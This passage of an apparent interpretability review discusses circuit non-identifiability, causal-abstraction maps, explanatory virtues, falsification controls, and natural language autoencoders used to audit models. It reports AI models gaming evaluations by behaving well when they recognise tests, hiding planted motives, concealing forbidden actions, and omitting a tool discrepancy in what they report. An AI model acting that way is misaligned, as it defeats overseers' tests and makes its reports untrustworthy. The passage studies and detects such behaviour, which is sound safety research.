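The number of explanations rose with the size of the network. As hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. But networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for their behaviour, at least up to four gates. Language models do many things with the same neurons, so their behaviour may also have fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their result might not apply to language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. Repeated searches on the Pythia models also returned different circuits, although those circuits seemed to share one mechanism.

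### Why a flexible map can match any algorithm

In the XOR experiments, the researchers assigned variables to whole neurons. The problem gets worse if the map between activations and variables can take any form. Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted maps can align any network with any algorithm, and a small example shows why.

In the natural algorithm for the earlier task of judging whether two pairs of objects match, b1 is 1 if the first pair is equal, b2 is 1 if the second pair is equal, and the answer is 1 if b1 = b2. Geiger and colleagues describe a different machine that also has two variables. The first, d1, is 1 if the first pair is equal, but nothing uses it. The second, d2, is the final answer, which the machine computes from all four objects in one step and then copies to its output.

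This machine seems to work differently from the algorithm. But we can translate its variables into the algorithm's:

b1 = d1, and b2 = 1 if d1 = d2, otherwise 0

Suppose both pairs are equal, so that all four variables are 1. The algorithm predicts that setting b1 to 0, with b2 still at 1, will change the answer to 0. In the machine, this means setting d1 to 0. To keep b2 at 1, d2 must equal d1, so we also set d2 to 0. The machine then outputs 0, as predicted. Every other intervention also works, because the translation calculates the new answer and writes it into d2.

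A flexible map can do the same in a neural network. If every input produces a different activation, the map can recognise the input, calculate the algorithm's variables and, after a swap, choose an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Sutter and colleagues' proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- no two inputs share an activation at any layer;
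- some activation at every layer leads to each possible output;
- the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the assumption about distinct activations holds almost surely for transformers with random weights. The last assumption may not be necessary in practice, since they aligned an indirect-object algorithm with small Pythia models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task.

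The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names absent from the training set, accuracy was low. A map that has memorised names hasn't found a general variable, so testing on new kinds of input is a good defence. But it is a partial one, because the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, even in models with random weights.

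Flexible maps also make it harder to say where a variable is. In a small network trained on the two-pairs task, the variables seemed to become hard to find by the third layer with linear maps, but could be found in every layer with nonlinear ones. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. In the machine above, b2 is only in the relation between d1 and d2.

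### Restricting the map

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, or only the rotations that DAS uses. This rules out the two-pairs translation, because no linear map can check whether d1 equals d2. Sutter and colleagues recommend this restriction when there is independent reason to think the model encodes the variable linearly. Their linear maps aligned well only with trained models, but they admit they can't formally justify treating this as evidence for linear encoding.

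But linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an absurd hypothesis about agreement, that a model uses singular verbs for men and plural verbs for women. Suppose activations at the subject have two coordinates, (g, n). The first, g, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and does not affect the verb. The second, n, is 1 for a singular subject, and the model writes "is" when n is positive and "are" when n is negative. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, 1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, 1), so the model correctly writes "is" after both.

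If the hypothesis were true, patching the gender from the second phrase into the first would produce "are". DAS patches along a single direction, and the best it can do here is the diagonal between the two coordinates, v = (0.71, −0.71). This changes (−1, 1) to (0, 0), exactly on the boundary between the two verbs. A general linear map has more freedom, because it can read along one direction, r, and write along another, w:

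patched = base + (r·source − r·base) w, with r·w = 1

With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, −1), the patched activation is

(−1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1) = (1, −1)

and the model writes "are". The intervention has connected a property that the model ignores to a direction that controls the verb. If g were −3 and 3 instead of −1 and 1, the rotation would succeed as well, giving (0, −2). So restricting the search to rotations makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

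Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a map in Pythia-1B. It was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, and it made the subject's gender control the number of the verb. That result is harmless in itself because nobody would propose that hypothesis, but their other example is more worrying. Researchers had reasonably supposed that Llama 3.1 8B uses a carried digit when it adds two-digit numbers, but DAS had not found it convincingly. The more flexible map revealed something that behaved like a carried digit under intervention. Yet removing the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model evidently doesn't need those dimensions to add, though self-repair could hide some of the damage.

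Sutter and colleagues also suggest a geometric check. For ordinary subject–verb agreement, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects overlapped with the direction that changed the verb. For the two spurious variables, the two directions were at right angles. The check is a useful warning sign but not a definition, because the researchers have no general test for whether two directions are causally unrelated in a model.

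### Simplicity and other virtues

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they choose between them on other grounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, want interpretability researchers to do this systematically. They cite a case in which two groups studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and gave seemingly valid explanations that proposed incompatible mechanisms.

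Their list of "explanatory virtues" comes from several traditions in the philosophy of science. It includes accuracy on the data at hand, success on new data, simplicity, appeal to general laws, and the ability to account for several observations together. They define most of these mathematically. The score for explaining observations together, which they call co-explanation, is

log [P(all the observations) / (P(observation 1) × P(observation 2) × …)]

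where each P is the probability according to the explanation. Suppose one explanation of agreement says that a single head handles both "The keys to the cabinet" and "The keys that the man sees". It predicts that ablating the head will either harm both or harm neither, with probability ½ each. A rival explanation treats the two constructions as separate and gives each a probability of ½. If the ablation harms both, the joint probability is ½ according to the first explanation and ¼ according to the second. With logarithms to base 2, the first scores 1 bit for co-explanation and the second scores 0.

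Another virtue, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. An explanation E has this virtue if no small change to it would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that E gives to the data. Suppose that adding "except after the word *scissors*" makes an explanation 10 bits more complex. If the exception improves the fit by 4 bits, the score falls by 6 and the exception isn't worth having. If it improves the fit by 15 bits, the score rises by 5, so the original explanation was too easy to improve.

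Simplicity scores are good at penalising explanations patched up after the fact, but less good at choosing between explanations that were reasonable from the start. Simplicity could mean few parts, a short description or a short program, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that these measures can rank explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that having one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation in favour of a quite different one.

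The simplest explanation can also be wrong. The four-neuron network runs both algorithms, but an explanation that includes only one of the circuits is simpler. Training doesn't necessarily produce simple mechanisms, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small show. So it seems safer to use simplicity only to choose between explanations that predict the effects of the same interventions equally well.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think current methods neglect simplicity and general principles. They see more promise in compact proofs, in which researchers use an explanation to shorten a formal proof about the model's performance. The explanation must be correct to support the proof and specific to shorten it much.

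### Accepting several explanations

Requiring a single correct explanation may be too strict. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Wu and colleagues relied partly on this kind of argument when they defended DAS against the criticism that it finds illusions.

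Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is a unique correct explanation in terms of the structures a model has learned. They adapt an argument for scientific realism, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't roughly true. In their version, if an explanation predicts a model's activations very well at every layer, and interventions confirm its account of what those activations represent, it would be a miracle if the explanation were badly wrong.

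This is a good argument that an explanation isn't completely made up, but a weaker one that only one explanation can be right. In the XOR network, 159 assignments passed the causal test perfectly, so passing it wasn't remarkable for any of them. The argument is stronger when an explanation makes surprising predictions about cases that weren't used to find it, because a flexible map is least likely to get those right by chance.

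The pragmatic position has a similar weakness. Two explanations may predict the same result for everything tested so far but different results for the next case. For example, "the verb agrees with the subject" and "the verb agrees with the nearest noun" may fit the tests equally well if none includes a phrase like "The keys to the cabinet". Researchers can reasonably accept several explanations if they are translations of one another and predict the same result for every intervention that matters. If the predictions differ, researchers should run the experiment that distinguishes them.

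### Saying what would refute a claim

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, turns this into a rule for experiments. Each piece of evidence for a causal claim needs a control that keeps everything else as similar as possible but removes the specific variable. Only the difference counts:

specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of the control

If patching along a "plural" direction moves the logit difference by 2.0, and patching along a control direction moves it by 1.4, only the remaining 0.6 is evidence about the plural.

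| Evidence | Other possible reason | Result that would undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A few heads account for most of the effect | These heads matter for any next word | Other heads in the same layers, with similar general importance, account for as much |
| Patching from a plural phrase makes "are" more likely | Any foreign activation disturbs the choice | Patching from a different singular phrase has the same effect |
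| A direction predicts the subject's number | The model carries the information but doesn't use it | A direction fitted to shuffled number labels changes the verb as much |

Eftekharizadeh used these controls to test whether the real cause of a model's answer affects the computation that produces its explanation, even when the explanation doesn't mention it. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a certain wrong option. This sentence made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the expert.

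In the strongest case, a direction in the activations predicted the expert's choice almost perfectly (R² = 0.95), and intervening on it had a clear effect that was larger than the effect of a random direction with similar geometry. Many papers would have included no further controls. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels produced 61–76% of that effect. None of the evidence from the three models passed its control. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control interventions had changed its activations by different amounts, so that result is hard to interpret.

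Eftekharizadeh requires a causal claim to pass the control, but doesn't treat passing as proof. A claim that fails is only "not established", since the model might use the variable in a way that the experiment missed. Researchers also have to choose the layer and the method before they see the final test results, so that they can't keep trying until something works.

These controls would not catch every error described above. The false link between gender and verb number would probably pass the shuffled-label control, because the intervention does depend on the subject's gender. To expose it, researchers would also have to remove the direction on ordinary text and check whether the model's choice of verb gets worse.

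## How complete an explanation has to be

Eftekharizadeh's controls test a single causal claim, such as which direction makes a model write "are". A claim like this could pass them while almost everything else in the model remained unknown. Researchers disagree about whether such a partial explanation is enough. Some want to understand whole networks, while others want only enough understanding to solve a particular safety problem. Since 2025, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved toward the second goal.

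### The case for understanding the whole network

The main safety argument for completeness is that a complete explanation could show that something is absent from a model, such as a hidden goal. Behavioural tests can't show this, because a model with a hidden goal could behave well whenever it recognises a test. Researchers could rule out such a goal by searching a complete inventory of what the model represents and computes, but if the inventory were incomplete, the goal could be in the missing part.

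In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) presents the work on superposition as groundwork for much larger ambitions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that better interpretability could help set bounds on the errors a model might make, which is a more modest claim than the inventory argument.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) gives two other reasons to aim for full understanding. One is that it would let researchers distinguish between hypotheses they can't tell apart from behaviour, such as whether a model is scheming. Gao compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals little, and the overall picture can be misleading. A debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the running program directly, can expose several wrong assumptions at once.

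The other reason is that future AI systems will probably differ a lot from today's. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. Gao also expects understanding to compound. For example, an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, would teach researchers a lot about making an interpretable GPT-2.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits. The indirect-object circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, well over a thousand channels in total. In the weight-sparse transformers mentioned earlier, Gao and colleagues can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Their test is also somewhat stricter, because they replace everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training text rather than only over prompts for the same task. Gao guesses that the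 techniques will extend from these specially trained models to existing ones, but nobody has shown this yet.

It is hard to say how far away the goal is. A demanding test would replace a model's activations with ones simulated from their written explanations, then check whether the model performs as well as before. According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can think of, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker tests.

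### The case for stopping when the problem is solved

Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction on 1 December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend starting from a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI and suits the team's skills. Researchers then choose a proxy task with measurable results, where success would change their minds about whether they are making progress. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and design new ones only if those fail. They can also explore open-endedly, but they set a time limit and check the findings on a proxy task at the end.

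An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a partial explanation can be useful. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests had dropped to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. This showed that the 0% was misleading, and the researchers only needed to know which direction to subtract, not how the model recognises a test. The 8% isn't a precise estimate of how the model would behave outside tests, since the subtraction removed only part of the awareness and may have had side effects.

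The DeepMind team's experience with dictionaries also contributed to the change. For much of 2024, they judged sparse autoencoders by how well they rebuilt activations with a given number of active latents. They now think this was a mistake, because nobody knew how much a given reduction in error mattered. They learned more from practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, where their dictionaries did worse than linear probes. They still don't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed with enough time and investment. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports a gloomier view, that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

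One commenter on the announcement objected that major discoveries are hard to justify in advance. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be useful for, and a rule that work must prove useful within ten years might have stopped them. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the more specific criticism that if interpretability methods have to beat prompting and other simple baselines, projects will survive based on whether they beat those baselines rather than how much they teach researchers about how models work.

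That is a drawback, but without strong baselines, sparse autoencoders would still look like good classifiers. A research group can reasonably judge tools and discoveries by different standards, as long as it doesn't present a discovery as a tool.

The comments on Gao's post contain a better argument against relying only on pragmatic methods. Many of these methods produce a warning signal, and developers will be tempted to train against it. If they train a model until a deception probe stops responding, the model may have stopped deceiving, or it may have learned to deceive in a way the probe misses. Someone who understood the cause of the deception would have a better chance of removing it, and might be harder to fool.

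### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic had long been the group best known for the ambitious programme of decomposing models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that its team had moved away from this goal over the previous year. The team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, and research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

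One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. But Lindsey also describes several needs that have become more urgent. Developers currently catch many problems by reading a model's output and written reasoning, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To investigate such an incident, researchers often need to know what the model was representing when it acted.

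These are good reasons to work on monitoring now, but urgency doesn't show that full understanding is impossible. Lindsey reports that one alternative, translating activations into text, is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be its main safeguard.

### What an inventory could rule out

The inventory argument is valid if the inventory is complete. Today's inventories are incomplete, and even a small gap can matter a great deal. Suppose a dictionary reconstructs the activation (10, 1) as (10, 0). The squared error is 1 out of a squared length of 101, so the dictionary has captured about 99% of the squared length. But a later neuron whose only input is the second coordinate would receive 0 instead of 1.

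Rare features are even easier to miss. If a feature appears once in a billion tokens, with a squared length of 1, leaving it out raises the average squared error by only a billionth. A secret trigger for bad behaviour could be that rare. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's suggestion that a large part of what neural networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

An unexplained part is harmless if we can show that it is too small to change the outcome. This is easy after the last layer, where the logit difference is linear in the stream vector. If w is the direction that separates two answers and the unexplained part has length r, then, leaving aside rescaling,

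change in logit difference ≤ ‖w‖ × r

With ‖w‖ = 3 and r = 0.5, the missing part can change the result by at most 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so it can't reverse the choice if the explained part favours the safe answer by 4. In earlier layers, this limit quickly becomes too loose to be useful, because later computation can amplify a small difference. The calculation also covers only the prompts on which someone has measured the error.

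Even a complete list of units would not be enough if harm can come from a combination of harmless ones, as Nanda fears with neurons. A coding model might have latents for "this variable holds a password", "write to a log file" and "nobody will review this part". Each has ordinary uses, but together they could lead the model to save passwords where an attacker can find them. A dictionary with a million latents has about 500 billion pairs and 1.7 × 10^17 sets of three, far too many to check one by one.

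Supporters of full reverse engineering can answer that they want the connections as well as the units. They could then start from a harmful output and trace back everything that might cause it, without checking every combination. But they would have to know they had found every route. A commenter on Gao's post argues that this makes the goal unattainable, because a perfect answer to even one question about a model has to rule out hidden structure anywhere else in it. The commenter used to hope for very strong arguments short of proof, but self-repair and negative heads have made that hope harder to sustain.

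Another commenter wonders whether each kind of text might need its own mechanistic explanation. If so, researchers could explain every prompt they had examined and still be unable to say much about a new kind of text.

An entry for deception in an inventory of a model's features doesn't show that the model deceives its users, because a model must represent lying to summarise a detective story. Researchers also need to know when the model uses that feature and for what.

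Showing that something is present requires a much less complete explanation than showing that it is absent. A single well-tested direction can be enough to show that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, whatever else the model contains. Partial explanations are therefore good for finding problems but poor for ruling them out. They are mostly enough for the pragmatic programme, but not for anyone who wants a guarantee.

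### Describing an activation in words

The methods that Lindsey calls tractable work on the whole activation rather than splitting it into parts. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns the activation into a short text, then tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build an NLA from copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, writes the text. Another, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study and turns the text back into an activation.

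Training has two stages. The first uses ordinary examples, because an untrained verbaliser produces nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. The researchers cut off texts at random points and save the activation at the last token. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would need to keep track of at that point to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to produce Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the answer.

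The two copies then train together:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes several possible descriptions.
2. The reconstructor reads each description z, without seeing h or the original text, and produces an activation R(z).
3. The training program computes the squared error ‖h − R(z)‖² for each description.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions with a low error. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its original way of writing.

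The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because it outputs discrete words, and gradients of the error can't flow back through them. To illustrate what the reward does with an invented two-dimensional example, suppose the activation at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" is (0.8, 0.6).

| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| "A plural subject is waiting for its verb" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.08 |
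| "A piece of furniture" | (0, 1) | 0.80 |

Training would make the first description more likely because the reconstructor did better with it, without anyone having checked whether it was true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of variance explained, where 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always giving the average activation, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The first stage of training reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the second reached 0.6 to 0.8. Even the best descriptions therefore leave at least a fifth of the variance unexplained, so they are not a complete inventory of the activation.

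Because the training rewards only reconstruction, the two copies could develop a code that only they can read. In some early runs without the first stage, the descriptions turned into garbled text while reconstruction improved. The researchers tested the finished NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling the points in them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

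### Testing and using the descriptions

Researchers can also use the descriptions to design interventions. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse instead, changing related words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. When they scaled this difference up enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. But the steering worked only about half the time, and it may just have promoted the word "mouse".

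A second experiment avoids that problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, an edit that didn't involve odd numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random push of the same kind. This is better evidence that the description had captured something the model used. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

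Anthropic has used NLAs mainly to generate hypotheses. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. Researchers probably would not have thought to train a probe for this problem in advance.

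NLAs also detect signs that a model recognises it is being tested when its output doesn't mention this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding and on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts from eleven tests to be more realistic, the signs became less common or stayed at the same level in each test.

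The researchers read only 50 tokens per answer and counted the answer if any of them showed a sign that the model suspected a test, so these percentages don't measure how strongly it suspected one. In a test about blackmail, fewer cases were found with the NLA than in the model's written reasoning, because the sample usually missed the relevant passage. Even tokens right next to a written suspicion often showed no sign of it.

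The most direct test of auditing used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted motive. Its training included a fictional research paper about the biases of reward models, the models that grade answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor had to discover the common motive behind dozens of such habits.

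Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general text had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive. The choice of layer mattered, since explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Auditors who could search the pretraining text often found the fictional paper almost immediately, so the NLA gave them no advantage.

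That is a clear improvement, but it would be little comfort to a company trying to show that its model has no hidden goal. Suppose one model in ten has such a goal, and an auditor finds it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the probability of a hidden goal is

(0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) = 0.086

or 8.6%, down from 10%. An auditor with a success rate of 90% would bring it down to 1.1%.

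### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model has just read. For the couplet about the rabbit, one description included the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a passage on Korean history, another named a historical source that was not in the passage. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about details, and claims were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

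The reconstructor helps only a little in finding the errors. Removing a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one, but only on average. Anyone can check a claim about the text by reading it, but that doesn't work for a claim that the model is trying to mislead a grader, which is the kind of claim an auditor cares about most.

The verbaliser can make false claims because it is itself a language model and can infer things that the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe is much less able to do this. Hewitt and Liang had the same worry about powerful probes, and the verbaliser is far more powerful than those. Researchers also can't tell which part of the activation led to which words.

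In the auditing experiment, the NLA started as a copy of the model with the planted motive, so its own weights already contained the fictional paper. When it wrote about biased reward models, it may have decoded this from the activation, or an activation about chocolate may have triggered information stored in its own weights. The clue would be useful to an auditor either way, but it would be an accurate description of the activation only in the first case.

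Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirm important findings by other means. The verbaliser also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token is impractical in transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens, and researchers have to sample tokens from them instead.

### Activation oracles and the Jacobian lens

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware that this is a test?" Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name in work that Anthropic lists under December 2025. Training an oracle requires activations for which the right answer is already known, for example because an earlier instruction told the model what to talk about. An NLA doesn't need such answers after its first stage.

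Oracles are convenient when the auditor knows what to ask, but they can also guess an answer from the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to about ten percentage points. When asked about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The oracles' training data came from a single narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

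The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a list of words that stand for the concepts it represents, without using a second language model. It does this with a single linear map for each layer, made by averaging Jacobians over many tokens. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, which here gives the effect of a small change in an activation on what the model computes later.

A few noisy tokens can badly distort the average. If one entry of the matrix is 1.0 and 1.2 at two tokens and −4.0 at a third, its average is −0.6, which has the wrong sign for the first two. Ayonrinde and Lindsey, in the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, reduce this problem with the J++ lens. They group similar activations, compute a separate average for each group, and then combine the averages with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. In their tests, the new lens was better at revealing the intermediate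 steps of a model's reasoning, though they describe these results as preliminary.

A linear map can't produce a made-up quotation, but it can still produce misleading words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey filter out some of these. Its output is also limited to separate words, whereas an NLA's output can express a relation, such as "the user's first language is really Russian".

### Explaining a model or reporting on it

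By the standards of the previous section, NLAs and activation oracles report on a model rather than explain it. They describe its state at one layer and token, but not how earlier layers produced that state or how later ones use it. Steering with an edited description can add one causal link, as steering with a dictionary latent can. The Jacobian lens is slightly closer to an explanation because it is built from effects on later computation. But these effects are averaged over many texts and don't show which heads and MLPs produced the answer to a particular prompt.

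A report can lead to an explanation, as in this example from the audit of Opus 4.6. The model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before it used the tool. An attribution graph then showed some of the steps. In the graph, latents for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

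*Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes putting the steps of that computation into words with a "natural language transcoder", which would describe the difference between what enters the layers and what leaves them. Even if this works, a good description of the change would not show that the layers made it in the way the text describes. Researchers would have to test that with interventions.
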